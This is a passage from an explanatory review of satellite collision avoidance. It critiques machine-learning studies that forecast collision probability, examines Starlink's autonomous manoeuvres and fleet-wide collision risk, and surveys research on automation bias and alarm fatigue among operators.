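Another reason is that similar events can develop differently. The team created thousands of simulated cases by varying the positions and uncertainties in a few baseline cases, and those from the same baseline often behaved in completely different ways. A forecast of the final Pc also depends on future tracking, which physics alone does not determine, because someone has to point a sensor at the object. Routine manoeuvres are also hard to include in a model.

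The team's other main objection is that operators must be able to explain their decisions. An analyst can trace a rise in Pc to a shorter predicted miss distance or a smaller covariance, and ask for new tracking to check it. A neural network returns a number without any physical reasoning, so the analyst has little to check before deciding whether to spend fuel moving the satellite.

This objection has limits, because a forecast that can be explained can still be wrong. NASA's fuzzy system used rules that people could read, and it still performed poorly. Operators could also come to trust an unexplained model if it had a long record of correct forecasts. But dangerous events are so rare that no collision-warning model has such a record, and 27 high-risk events are too few to establish one. Until the evidence improves, operators have good reason to insist on explanations.

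NASA does see a narrower use for learned models in identifying the conjunctions that deserve an analyst's attention. People and conventional software would still assess the risk and decide whether to move the satellite. A model's mistakes would then do less harm, provided that a low ranking never removes an event from the ordinary Pc checks. If analysts look only at the top of the model's list, ranking a dangerous conjunction too low can have the same effect as deciding not to move.

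### High accuracy with no detections

Because dangerous events are so rare, a model can miss all of them and still be almost perfectly accurate. In *Machine learning-based risk classification of space debris conjunction events* (2026), Kalyanaraman, Ansuman and colleagues studied 2,531 conjunctions, of which 12 had a collision probability (Pc) above 1 in 10,000. A model that called every conjunction safe would be 99.5% accurate. Their baseline model, a random forest, was 99.44% accurate on the test data but caught none of the risky events. Three other standard methods, including a support vector machine, also caught none, with accuracies of 99.4% or more.

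When risky events are rare, a model trained to make as few mistakes as possible will tend to flag very few events. To counter this, Kalyanaraman and colleagues used a technique called SMOTE, which creates artificial risky events by blending the features of real ones. They did this only in the training data, so the artificial events could not distort the test. They also lowered the score above which an event was classed as risky, choosing the cut-off with the highest F2.

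The new model caught every risky event in the test, but its precision was only 15%, or about six false alarms for each correct warning. Accuracy fell to 95.12%. The researchers propose using the model as a first filter. Of 10,000 messages, it would pass about 500 to detailed physics software, and analysts would then review about 50.

Perfect recall is weak evidence here because the test contained so few risky events. The researchers set aside 30% of the data for testing, which would include about three or four of the 12 risky events. However, they mention elsewhere that the training data contained six, which would leave six for the test. They also do not state which data they used to choose the cut-off. If they used the test data, the result would make the model look better than it is.

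The published figures are also inconsistent. A precision of 15% and a recall of 100% give an F2 of 0.47, not the reported 0.61. An accuracy of 95.12% on about 760 test events implies about 37 false alarms, but the paper mentions 11.

A more basic problem is that the test did not involve forecasting, because the model used the last message before TCA to classify whether Pc was above 1 in 10,000. Conventional software can calculate Pc from the same message and compare it with the threshold, and by this definition of "risky" it would make no mistakes. A learned model could still save computing time, but the test does not show that it can identify a dangerous conjunction earlier than existing methods.

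### Labels that are not collisions

Nearly all these studies define a "high-risk" event as one with a high calculated Pc, but their thresholds differ. The threshold was 1 in a million in ESA's competition and 1 in 100 million for NASA's simpler network. This makes recall and precision hard to compare between studies and hard to relate to an operator's needs. Suppose a model found all 515 of ESA's high-risk events with no false alarms. An operator with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would consider only 30 of them worth a manoeuvre, so by that standard the model's precision would be 6%.

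The final Pc may also be out of date. For some events in ESA's full data, the last message came days before TCA, so even a perfect forecast of that message's Pc would be a poor guide to the danger at closest approach. This is one reason most of the high-risk events could not be used as test cases.

Labels based on Pc also count many poorly tracked conjunctions as safe, as the previous section explained. The false alarms that Kalyanaraman and colleagues examined may be an example. Their predicted miss distances were between 200 and 500 m, with uncertainties of more than 1 km. The researchers describe the passes as very close but not dangerous, but with uncertainties that large, the data can't show whether a pass is dangerous. An analyst may have needed to request more tracking for some of them.

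### The events that operators acted on

Another distortion comes from the operators' own manoeuvres. ESA excluded messages issued before a manoeuvre from its data, because nobody can use them to predict the new path that the later messages describe. This was reasonable for a forecasting competition, but it removed many of the cases that analysts had considered most dangerous.

The loss may be large compared with what remains. ESA made 28 avoidance manoeuvres in 2018 alone, almost as many as the 30 events with a collision probability of at least 1 in 10,000 left in its data for 2015 to 2019.

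The deletions may also bias a model trained on the remaining events. In most of those events, operators chose not to move the satellite, often because they expected the risk to fall. The model may therefore underestimate how often a high Pc two days before TCA stays high. The winning team's rule of lowering the highest forecasts could have the same flaw.

Researchers could recover some of the missing events by calculating where the satellite would have been without the burn and comparing that path with later tracking of the other object. The result would be an estimate, but it would give the model examples of the most important decisions.

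Using a learned model would make the problem worse. If operators moved their satellites whenever the model raised an alarm, those events would drop out of the training data for its next version. *Should I stay or should I go?* (Pérez Hernández, Lubián-Arenillas and colleagues, 2022) warns that introducing such models can change the data because operators may shift their attention. It recommends constant supervision and repeated validation.

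### From one mission to another

A model that works for one satellite may not work for another, because satellites at different altitudes encounter different kinds of debris and experience different amounts of drag. When Uriot and colleagues reduced ESA's messages to two combined variables, the messages from some missions formed visibly separate clusters. The organisers had split the data without balancing the missions, so some missions had too many high-risk events in the test set and others too few. A team could therefore have lost points because the training data contained few dangerous events from a satellite that was common in the test set.

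Training results suggest that some of what a model learns could transfer between satellites. In the LightGBM models that beat the baseline, information about the secondary object accounted for 23% of the improvement during training, while information about ESA's own satellite accounted for only 9%. Most of the rest came from quantities that describe the encounter, such as the latest Pc. A model that relied heavily on information about ESA's satellite would probably be learning rules for particular missions. Even so, Uriot and colleagues recommend starting with a single satellite and then testing whether the model works for others.

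### Forecasting the next message

More recent work has tried to forecast only the next message. Tok, Yağlıoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Using a Hybrid TCN-Transformer Model for a CDM-Based Conjunction Analysis Framework*, used messages from TÜBİTAK UZAY, a Turkish space research institute. They wanted to give satellites with electric engines more time, because their weak thrust makes avoidance manoeuvres slow.

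Their neural network has two parts. One detects changes between neighbouring messages, and the other weights each message by its importance in the whole series. The researchers kept all the messages about an event together, so the network could not be trained on part of an event and tested on the rest. Of 133 test events, 16 had a Pc of at least 1 in a million in the next message. The network caught 13 of them, missed three and raised five false alarms, which gives a recall of 81% and a precision of 72%.

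Tok and colleagues do not compare the network with a baseline that repeats the latest collision probability. That baseline is likely to be even stronger for predicting one message ahead than it was in ESA's competition, because the next message often comes only hours later and may contain no new tracking of the debris. The network's precision would also fall where dangerous events are rarer. They made up 12% of this test set but 3.4% of ESA's data, and at ESA's rate, its precision would be about 40%.

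Some of the errors would have mattered to an operator. In one event, Pc rose to about 1 in 8,100, but the network had forecast 1 in 51,000. An operator with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would have expected to leave the satellite where it was. In another event, the forecast was about six times too low, though still above that threshold. The researchers describe both errors as slight underestimates that stay within the same level of risk. That is true for a threshold of 1 in a million, but the first error crosses the 1 in 10,000 threshold that many operators use.

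### Forecasting a change in the risk level

The Spanish operations centre of EU SST had far more data. Pérez Hernández and colleagues used about 2.5 million messages from 160,000 events to predict whether an event's risk level would rise, fall or stay the same by the last message. The centre's risk levels are "info", "warning" and "alert". The researchers trained their model on messages from before March 2021 and tested it on later ones, which is closer to real use than a random split.

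| Forecast | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Risk level will fall | 86% | 7% |
| Risk level will stay the same | 64% | 91% |
| Risk level will rise | 72% | 57% |

In the study by Pérez Hernández and colleagues, the model predicted 86% of actual falls in risk level (its recall), but only 7% of its predictions of a fall were right (its precision). They confuse the two when they write that operators can trust the model when it predicts a fall because 86% of such forecasts are right. The model predicted a fall for about 90,000 messages, but only about 6,400 of these came from events whose risk level fell. The published figures also imply that about 16,000 came from events whose level rose. An operator who ignored messages with a predicted fall would have dismissed more than twice as many from events with rising risk as from events with falling risk.

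Recall and precision differ because of the base rate. The researchers had repeated the rarer cases in the training data until all three outcomes were equally common, and precision for predicted falls was 78% on that data. In the test data, only 1.3% of messages came from events whose risk level fell.

The model did not receive the current risk level as an input, so it could forecast a drop for an event already at "info", the lowest level. An operator could discard these wrong forecasts automatically, but the study does not report how much this would help.

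The model was right for 66% of the test messages. The simplest baseline, always answering "no change", would have been right for 73%, but it would never warn anyone of a rising risk. The model identified 72% of the messages that came before a rise, and more than half of the rises it predicted were correct, so its predictions could help an analyst decide what to watch more closely.

### Forecasting the uncertainty

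Another approach is to forecast the covariance and let conventional software calculate Pc. Every event has a covariance, so a model can learn from all events, not only the few dangerous ones. Metz, Letizia and Simon, one of whom worked for ESA's operations centre, tried this in *Implementation and Comparison of Data-Based Methods for Collision Avoidance in Satellite Operations* (2021), using a version of ESA's data that still identified the satellites.

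Their random forest forecast the uncertainty in the secondary object's final position from messages issued at least two days before closest approach. With those forecasts, the software correctly identified 72 of the 95 events whose final collision probability was above 1 in a million, and raised 35 false alarms. Its F2 score was 0.739, the same as the baseline's in the competition, but the two scores can't be compared directly because the test sets were different. The researchers used the final data for ESA's own satellite, assuming that an operator knows its own orbit well, so real-time forecasts might do somewhat worse.

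The largest errors occurred when sensors had observed the debris once at the start and the next several messages contained new data only about ESA's satellite. After the two-day cut-off, sensors observed the debris again and its uncertainty dropped sharply, which the model had not predicted. The final Pc depends on whether someone observes the object in time, which is the difficulty NASA described. About half of the messages in the data contained no new information about the secondary object.

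Metz and colleagues also offer a partial answer to the explainability objection. Using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input raised or lowered a particular forecast, they found that the random forest relied almost entirely on the uncertainties reported in earlier messages, so its forecast stayed close to the existing data. This would be useful to an analyst, but SHAP explains only how the model reached its forecast and can't predict whether a sensor will observe the debris tomorrow.

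The model can produce a range for Pc as well as a single value, which would let an analyst see when the outcome is still uncertain. For most of the high-risk events, however, the range extended down to 1 in 10³⁰, or practically zero. A range that wide reflects the uncertainty but gives the operator little help in deciding whether to prepare a burn.

### Correcting orbits and screening pairs

Learned models look more promising when they have many examples to learn from and predict a physical quantity. In a separate experiment, Pérez Hernández and colleagues trained a neural network to correct the predicted position of the secondary object. Conventional software still calculated the orbit, and the network estimated the error in the result. The researchers compared the corrected and uncorrected predictions with the position in the last message, which they treated as correct.

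The network reduced the error along the track, normally the largest, by about 30% for most of the period before TCA. If that error grows with the square of the time, a 30% reduction five days before TCA is equivalent to having tracking data about 20 hours newer. The network also reduced the error in height by about 20% until two days before TCA, but gave no improvement after that. It made predictions of speed along the track worse, and the researchers advise against using it for that.

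The improvement may not extend to new objects. The data covered 2,223 secondary objects in about 152,000 messages, and the researchers split the training and test data by event, not by object, so the network could have learned the typical errors of particular pieces of debris that appeared in both sets. The researchers also did not measure how the corrections would change Pc, which would also require a new covariance.

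Learned models can also help earlier, when software searches all the catalogued objects for close approaches. In *Artificial Intelligence for All vs. All Conjunction Screening* (2021), Stevenson, Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues worked with the French space agency CNES on a quick first filter for this search. They simulated 18,415 objects in low orbit for a week and checked all 170 million pairs for approaches within 20 km. Fewer than 1% of the pairs came that close, so they trained the model on 50,000 close pairs and 50,000 distant ones.

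The model combines a neural network with a set of decision trees and needs only one position and velocity for each object at the start of the week. The researchers report that it beat two conventional filters, one based on the heights of the orbits and the other on the smallest distance between the paths. They intend it to work alongside trusted physics software, which would examine every pair the model keeps. An operator can adjust the model to miss fewer close approaches, but it then passes more harmless pairs to that software.

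Simulation solves the shortage of examples, because the researchers can create as many close approaches as they need and know the right answer for each. But their simulation gave every object the same area-to-mass ratio, kept solar activity constant and left out manoeuvres. Real objects differ in how they respond to drag, so the test does not show how many real conjunctions the filter would discard. If the filter wrongly discards a pair, that pair never reaches the Pc calculation, so neither the later software nor an analyst could correct the mistake.

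## What happens when software decides to move the satellite?

Software with authority to move a satellite can react faster than a person and handle far more conjunctions, but its manoeuvres can make other operators' forecasts obsolete. The largest example is SpaceX's Starlink fleet, which has more than 10,000 satellites that start avoidance manoeuvres without human approval. They made 207,152 manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, an average of one every 76 seconds.

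### Inside Starlink's system

SpaceX sends conjunction data messages (CDMs) from the US military and from SpaceX's own platform to the satellites involved. An onboard system then plans a burn if the probability of collision (Pc) is above 3 in 10 million. It also applies miss-distance criteria, which SpaceX does not specify in its report to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

People still do some of the work. SpaceX's *Space station conjunction avoidance* describes how planners design trajectories weeks ahead to keep satellites far from space stations, and how an operations team monitors any close approaches that remain.

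SpaceX has not shown that any part of the system learns from data. Neither its FCC report nor its description of its tracking service, Stargaze, mentions machine learning, and software can compare Pc with a fixed number without it. The "AI" label comes from outside the company. In *Rethinking Satellite Operations*, Durrett quotes Alessio Bonucci of Boston Consulting Group, who says the satellites have "a good AI system". Bonucci gives no details and may mean automation.

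*Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* uses a learned model to choose the burns, but only in simulation. The researchers trained the model by trial and error, rewarding it for surviving, keeping its distance and saving fuel. It avoided a collision in 97.5% of 1,000 simulated cases in geosynchronous orbit, compared with 20.7% for a rule-based controller. Operators rarely lose satellites to collisions, so a test in which the rule-based controller failed about four times out of five was very different from normal operations.

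SpaceX has lowered its action threshold over the years. It was 1 in 100,000 in Space Explored's *SpaceX reaffirms importance of space sustainability for Starlink and other satellites* (2022), and later 1 in a million. Lewis and Skelton, in *Safety Considerations for Large Constellations of Satellites*, Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) and Pultarova (2026), in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, give the earlier manoeuvre counts from SpaceX's half-yearly reports:

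| Six months to | Avoidance manoeuvres |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 49,384 |
| November 2024 | 50,666 |
| May 2025 | 144,404 |
| November 2025 | 148,696 |
| May 2026 | 207,152 |

The number of Starlink avoidance manoeuvres quadrupled in two years, while the fleet grew from about 6,000 satellites to more than 10,000. But in 2025 SpaceX also lowered the collision probability that triggers a manoeuvre, from 1 in a million to 3 in 10 million. De Selding points out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that this makes the figures a poor measure of how crowded orbit has become. In ESA's records, each tenfold cut in the threshold roughly quadrupled the number of cases. If Starlink followed the same pattern, SpaceX's change would roughly double its manoeuvres without any extra traffic.

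SpaceX also reports 22 cases in the latest half-year in which a satellite did not reduce the risk as intended. In 19 of them, the forecast for the other object was late, inconsistent or inaccurate. Five of those 19 involved the same poorly tracked object, RBSP A, which has long booms and an eccentric orbit, and three involved satellites from the CAS Space launch of December 2025. In the remaining three of the 22 cases, the military's website, space-track.org, was temporarily down and messages arrived too late.

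SpaceX attributes none of these failures to the onboard planning, so better planning software would probably not have prevented them. They amount to about one for every 9,400 manoeuvres. The count includes only dangers that someone detected, so it can't measure how many the system missed entirely.

Stargaze is meant to provide fresher data. SpaceX says its nearly 30,000 star trackers record about 30 million passing objects a day. SatNews (2026) reports that SpaceX opened the service to outside operators on 25 August 2026 and requires them to submit their satellites' positions and planned manoeuvres. Small operators get free warnings they might not otherwise be able to afford, but SpaceX's competitors have to share their plans with the largest operator in orbit.

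### Small risks across a large fleet

A fleet's total collision risk depends on the number of conjunctions and the average risk that remains in each. If 10,000 satellites each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision in a year, the fleet has about a 10% chance of at least one. If the numbers of satellites and conjunctions both double, the operator has to halve the remaining risk per conjunction to keep the total the same.

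The number of conjunctions can grow faster than the fleet. Tommaso Sgobba, director of the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, told Pultarova that doubling the satellites in a band of orbits roughly quadruples the number of pairs to watch. This matters most where several operators share a band, because a single operator can arrange its own satellites to stay apart. Conjunctions with debris grow only in proportion to the fleet.

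Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, argues that this total could become serious for Starlink. He told Pultarova that an avoidance manoeuvre reduces Pc to about one in a million, which is negligible for one satellite. But a million such manoeuvres would leave one expected collision and, if the passes are independent, a 63% chance of at least one (1 − exp(−1)).

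Lewis expects Starlink to reach a million manoeuvres by June 2027. The counts in SpaceX's reports since December 2020 add up to about 676,000 by the end of May 2026, so at the latest rate it would reach a million around March 2027.

His figure of one in a million does not fit SpaceX's current threshold, however. A satellite that moves at 3 in 10 million would gain nothing from a burn that left a risk of one in a million. NASA recommends that a manoeuvre reduce Pc by a factor of about 32, which would take a conjunction just above SpaceX's threshold down to about 1 in 100 million. The choice of figure makes a large difference to the result for the 355,848 manoeuvres that Starlink made in the year to May 2026:

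| Risk left after each manoeuvre | Expected collisions | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million (Lewis) | 0.36 | 30% |
| 3 in 10 million (SpaceX's threshold) | 0.11 | 10% |
| 1 in 100 million (threshold divided by about 32) | 0.004 | 0.4% |

If every burn brings Pc below SpaceX's threshold, the second row is an upper limit for these conjunctions. This limit assumes that Pc is accurate and every burn goes as planned. It leaves out the far more numerous conjunctions in which the satellite did not move because Pc was below the threshold.

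Lewis and Skelton counted both kinds. Public forecasts for 2022 listed 1,603,137 conjunctions within 5 km of a Starlink satellite, with an average collision probability of 3.1 in a million. They divided the number of conjunctions by three, because the public data produce about three times as many as the military's messages, and divided the average probability by about three to allow for avoidance manoeuvres. That leaves some 534,000 conjunctions with an average probability of about one in a million, or 0.52 expected collisions. These figures imply about a 41% chance of at least one collision in the year, but Lewis and Skelton conclude only that some constellations face a collision risk of more than 10% a year.

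The estimate may be too high. It uses public orbits, which contain large errors, and the maximum Pc, which assumes whatever amount of uncertainty makes a collision most likely on each pass. The researchers found a similar average Pc in 4,716 military messages, but some of these were sent early, before the risk had fallen. In 2026 Lewis still described a collision with a working Starlink satellite as a future event. At the 2022 rate, a fleet would have only about a 12% chance of going four years without one.

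The FCC takes nearly the opposite view. It generally treats the collision risk as zero or near zero for spacecraft that can manoeuvre and whose operators have a process for avoiding collisions, and argues that the remaining risk may be an artefact of the models. It could be right that the remaining risk is small, but even a low probability of collision adds up over millions of conjunctions.

Lewis and Skelton also simulated a constellation of 36,000 satellites. When satellites manoeuvred at a collision probability threshold of 1 in 100,000, each made about 17 manoeuvres a year, but about one catastrophic collision a year still involved a working satellite. Lowering the threshold to 1 in a million cut this to about one every five years but doubled the number of manoeuvres. Most of the collisions came from conjunctions below the threshold. One had a collision probability of 1 in 13 million,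 too low to trigger a manoeuvre even under SpaceX's current rule. They ran the simulation only four times at each threshold, so the rates are rough.

In a further run with a low failure rate, satellites in normal service accounted for nearly ten times as much risk as those in any other phase, including failed ones. Making satellites more reliable would therefore not remove most of the danger. More frequent manoeuvres have the drawback of making satellites harder to track accurately.

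### Aeolus in 2019 and OneWeb in 2021

Operators usually decide whose satellite will move by contacting each other directly, often by email (Hoover Institution, 2025). Two disputes involving Starlink show how this can go wrong.

On 2 September 2019, ESA moved its wind-measuring satellite Aeolus to avoid SpaceX's Starlink 44. The two operators had exchanged emails on 28 August, when the estimated collision probability was about 1 in 50,000, and neither saw a need to act. Later US military data raised the estimate to more than 1 in 1,000. ESA said SpaceX had told it that Starlink 44 would not be moved, so ESA moved Aeolus. SpaceX said that a fault in its on-call paging system had kept its operator from seeing the later messages, and that it would otherwise have worked out with ESA which satellite should move.

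In both accounts, the warning reached ESA in time and ESA moved its satellite. The failure was in communication. SpaceX's last reply was based on an old collision probability, and no rule determined which operator should move if SpaceX didn't reply again.

In spring 2021, a OneWeb satellite was climbing through Starlink's orbits when military warnings predicted a close pass with a Starlink satellite. OneWeb put the predicted miss distance at about 58 m and the chance of collision at 1.3%, and moved its satellite. Chris McLaughlin, OneWeb's head of government affairs, told the Wall Street Journal that SpaceX had switched off its automatic avoidance system and could do nothing to prevent a collision.

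SpaceX denied that there had been a close call and told the FCC that OneWeb had asked it to switch the system off so that OneWeb's satellite could make the agreed manoeuvre. The companies agreed about which satellite moved, but disagreed about how dangerous the pass was and how to interpret the shutdown. Switching the system off could have been sensible whichever company was right about the danger, because OneWeb could not plan a safe path if the Starlink satellite might also change course.

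### When both satellites move

Suppose satellite A is due to pass 100 m above satellite B. A's software plans to raise A by 500 m, which should increase the gap to 600 m. B's software uses the same forecast and plans to raise B by 500 m, which should put it 400 m above A. If both satellites move, A will still pass 100 m above B.

Each plan looks safe when checked against the other satellite's old path. Another round of screening would reveal the mistake, but it must come early enough to allow another burn. SpaceX publishes new Starlink trajectories every hour, while the military screens every eight hours. If both systems respond to the new screening in the same way, they could cancel each other's manoeuvres again.

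*Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* warns of a series of counter-manoeuvres. Oktenli also worries that one fleet's manoeuvre could invalidate another's forecast and prompt a second manoeuvre, creating new conjunctions, though he does not consider a cascade inevitable.

One solution is to decide in advance who will move. In 2021 NASA and SpaceX agreed that Starlink satellites would avoid NASA's spacecraft. Under the agreement, quoted in Tesla North's *SpaceX and NASA Sign Agreement to Help Avoid Collisions with Starlink Satellites* (2021), NASA "will maintain its planned trajectory unless otherwise informed by SpaceX". This lets Starlink's software plan around a path that should stay the same.

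For satellites crossing Starlink's orbits, SpaceX often divides responsibility by time. The other operator handles the conjunction while closest approach is still far off, and SpaceX takes over nearer the time. A Starlink satellite can then still move if the first manoeuvre fails or only partly reduces the risk. For this to work, the other operator must publish its satellite's new path before SpaceX takes over and make no further manoeuvres after that. A late burn would bring back the risk that the two satellites' manoeuvres conflict.

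Outside these arrangements, other satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in the latest half-year. Starlink nearly always gives way, which avoids confusion as long as the other satellite stays on its path, but this would work less well with another fleet that followed the same rule. Pultarova reports that China's Thousand Sails constellation will probably occupy similar regions. Lewis thinks the only safe way to manage several constellations is to keep their orbits from crossing, but the first operator to occupy an altitude could then exclude everyone else.

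### Software that leaves the decision to people

ESA's CREAM project is meant to let operators wait longer before deciding whether to move a satellite. Schaus, Andriof and colleagues (2022) describe research on moving some of the calculations, such as orbit determination, onto the satellite in *First Results of ESA’s Collision Risk Assessment and Automated Mitigation Programme*. They also tested neural networks that would pick out critical conjunctions early for a possible late or onboard decision.

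CREAM is also studying late commands and late cancellations. If an operator waits to send a command and then loses contact, the satellite stays on its dangerous path. If the operator loads the burn beforehand and plans to cancel it if the risk falls, losing contact can lead to an unneeded manoeuvre. The second failure is usually less serious, but other operators have to know that the satellite may follow either of two paths.

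CREAM therefore includes a prototype platform where operators can exchange data and agree on manoeuvres. The platform checks the data and keeps a tamper-resistant record of what each operator did. In a dispute like the one over Aeolus, such a record could show who had received which update.

The Spanish company GMV developed AUTOCA with the satellite operator Eutelsat and ESA. In *AUTOCA Autonomous Collision Avoidance System*, Stroe, Stanculescu and colleagues describe it as software that recommends a manoeuvre to an operator, who makes the final decision. A machine-learning model forecasts how the uncertainty in the secondary object's position will change. Conventional software then estimates how likely the collision probability (Pc) is to be above the threshold later.

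To apply the second step to the running example, where the predicted miss is 300 m and S is 200 m, suppose the learned model predicts that S will fall to 100 m tomorrow. At that uncertainty, Pc reaches 1 in 10,000 only if the new predicted miss is under about 225 m. The software weights the possible new positions by the present uncertainty and calculates about a 21% chance of a predicted miss that small. The operator therefore has good reason to wait, but should keep a burn ready.

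Autoca works backwards from closest approach to find out how long the operator can wait. It chooses the latest burn that would reduce the risk enough, then subtracts the time needed to send the commands, prepare the command files, check the new path for other conjunctions and hold a meeting. Stroe and colleagues suggest preparing the files before the final decision so the meeting can happen later.

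Their early tests used about 2.1 million messages from 151,106 events. The model's forecasts of the variance (the square of S) at closest approach were typically off by about 30%. In the running example, with a true S of 100 m, overestimating the variance by that much would raise the calculated Pc from 1 in 72,000 to 1 in 33,000. The error is tolerable for planning, but it could matter near a threshold. The tests covered only the forecasts, so they do not show whether autoca would recommend the right manoeuvres.

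### Separating authority from the estimate

Oktenli proposes dividing collision avoidance into three layers. The evidence layer estimates where the objects may be and how uncertain those estimates are. The decision layer compares possible actions and their drawbacks. The authority layer determines which manoeuvres software may start, under what conditions, and who can stop it or change its permissions.

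In this scheme, software might make small, reversible corrections on its own. It would need stronger evidence, coordination or human approval before making a large change of orbit, burning near a protected region or acting when the other operator's intentions are unclear. So it could treat two conjunctions with the same collision probability differently, for example if one involved old tracking data or a crewed spacecraft.

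Oktenli also wants the software's authority to narrow as the data get worse, which he calls "authority contraction". The software would have less freedom if the tracking was old, the models disagreed or the operators could not reach each other. It could still ask for new observations, prepare options or make the safest manoeuvre already approved for such conditions. A shortage of time alone would not give it more authority.

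A fixed Pc threshold does not provide this safeguard, because probability dilution can keep the software from acting when tracking is poor. Under Oktenli's proposal, poor tracking would itself be a reason to request observations or call a person, even when Pc is low.

The proposal is hard to apply because bad data and urgency often come together. In late 2025, another company's satellite manoeuvred without notice five hours before passing a Starlink satellite. Its operator's intentions were unclear, which would have reduced the software's authority under the proposal, yet the right response was for the Starlink satellite to move promptly. The proposal could handle this case only if Starlink's operator had approved a suitable emergency manoeuvre beforehand. Oktenli's essay does not test its principles on a fleet, so it is unclear how often such rules would delay a necessary burn.

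### Could people approve every manoeuvre?

In the late-2025 case, about four hours remained after the Starlink satellite had planned its manoeuvre, so a person could have checked it. SpaceX nevertheless argues for automation by saying that the avoidance might have failed if it had required human approval. The case shows that fast detection and screening were valuable, but not that requiring approval would have caused a collision.

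The number of manoeuvres is a stronger argument. Starlink made about 1,140 a day in the latest half-year. If a person spent ten minutes on each, the work would fill about 24 eight-hour shifts a day. A large company could pay for that, but ten minutes leaves little time for an independent check. Spending three hours on each would be closer to the detailed analysis ESA gives its serious alerts, but would take more than 400 shifts a day. Durrett quotes Shashank Narayan of the software company Synopsys, who says operators are finding manual review and coordination difficult to sustain.

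SpaceX's low threshold creates much of this workload. If Starlink's conjunctions follow the pattern in ESA's records, only about 35 of the 1,140 daily manoeuvres would involve a Pc above 1 in 10,000. People could review those and leave the rest to software. But the high-Pc cases may also be the most urgent, so the satellite would need permission to act if nobody answered in time.

Oktenli's proposal divides the work in a similar way. People would set and revise the limits on the software's actions and approve the exceptions. They would check fewer individual burns, but any mistake in the limits could affect thousands of satellites at once.

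## Do operators trust the warnings too much or too little?

Operators could trust the warnings too much and too little at the same time, because trusting an alarm when it sounds and trusting it when it is silent are separate habits. In experiments, frequent false alarms mainly make people slower to act on warnings, while frequent misses mainly make them less willing to relax when no warning comes. Hardly anyone has measured either habit in satellite operators, so most of the evidence comes from students using simulators and from air traffic control.

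### Four responses to an imperfect alarm

An operator can misjudge an alarm system in four ways:

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Acting on a false warning | Planning a burn although newer tracking data already rule out a collision |
| Relaxing because the system is silent | Forgetting about a conjunction that a model has ranked low |
| Ignoring warnings after many false ones | Leaving a message unread because the last fifty came to nothing |
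| Ceasing to look at the underlying data | Reading the Pc but not the covariance or the age of the tracking |

Moving a satellite for a warning that later proves false can still be the right decision. Psychologists call it an error of commission when an operator acts on a warning despite readily available evidence that it is wrong. An error of omission is failing to notice a problem because the automated system did not report it. Automation bias covers both errors. Complacency means checking an automated system too little, and alarm fatigue means responding less to important alarms after many false or irrelevant ones.

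People who stop looking at the underlying data are more likely to make both kinds of error, but looking at it does not always prevent them. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form, in which people follow the system without consulting evidence that contradicts it, from a strong form, in which they know about the evidence and follow the system anyway. Displaying the age of the tracking data next to the Pc might help an analyst with the weak form, but it would do little for one who had already read the age and still followed the system.

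How much operators should trust the warnings depends on how often the system is right. In the earlier base-rate example, only 19 of the detector's 518 flags were correct, but only one of the 9,482 conjunctions it did not flag was dangerous. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each unflagged conjunction would need about 1,580 hours. The analyst can sensibly leave most of them alone, and can also doubt each flag, as long as they check it before dismissing it.

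### Following an aid against the evidence

*Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simplified flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a point on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the instruments were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

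| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the six unannounced events | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | No instructions given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

With the aid, students missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% of the same events without it. They also followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all of them.

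On average, these students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. People may therefore depend heavily on a system they say they distrust, so asking operators how much they trust a tool is a poor way to find out how they will use it.

The aid still improved the students' total score. With it, they gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 that it got wrong. If the students had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would have stopped helping once it got about a fifth of the events wrong. But the total counts every event equally, and for a satellite operator, handling 11 routine conjunctions better would not make up for missing a collision.

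The students also had to do several things at once. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed earlier experiments and found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. If so, a controller at a small company who also plans instrument work and downloads data may be more prone to complacency than a specialist who only assesses conjunctions.

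### Why false alarms and misses have different effects

In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish two responses to a warning system. Compliance is the tendency to do what an alert calls for, and reliance is the tendency to do nothing when there is no alert. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, because they are evidence that a warning may be wrong but not that the system misses anything. Misses should likewise reduce only reliance, since they are evidence that the system overlooks things but not that its warnings are false.

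Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested how an automated aid's false alarms and misses affect the people using it. In 80 trials of 30 seconds, 32 students each followed a moving target with a joystick while checking whether a gauge had left its safe range, which took some mental arithmetic. This failure occurred in half of the trials. One group had no aid, and another had an aid that was always right. A third group's aid raised 32 false alarms but missed no failures, and a fourth group's aid missed 32 failures but raised no false alarms, so both faulty aids were right in 60% of trials. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

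| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a true alarm | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Accepted a false alarm | – | – | 35% | – |
| Accepted silence when all was well | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Accepted silence when the gauge had failed | – | – | – | 5% |
| Time to report a failure after a true alarm | 0.91 s (no alarm) | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

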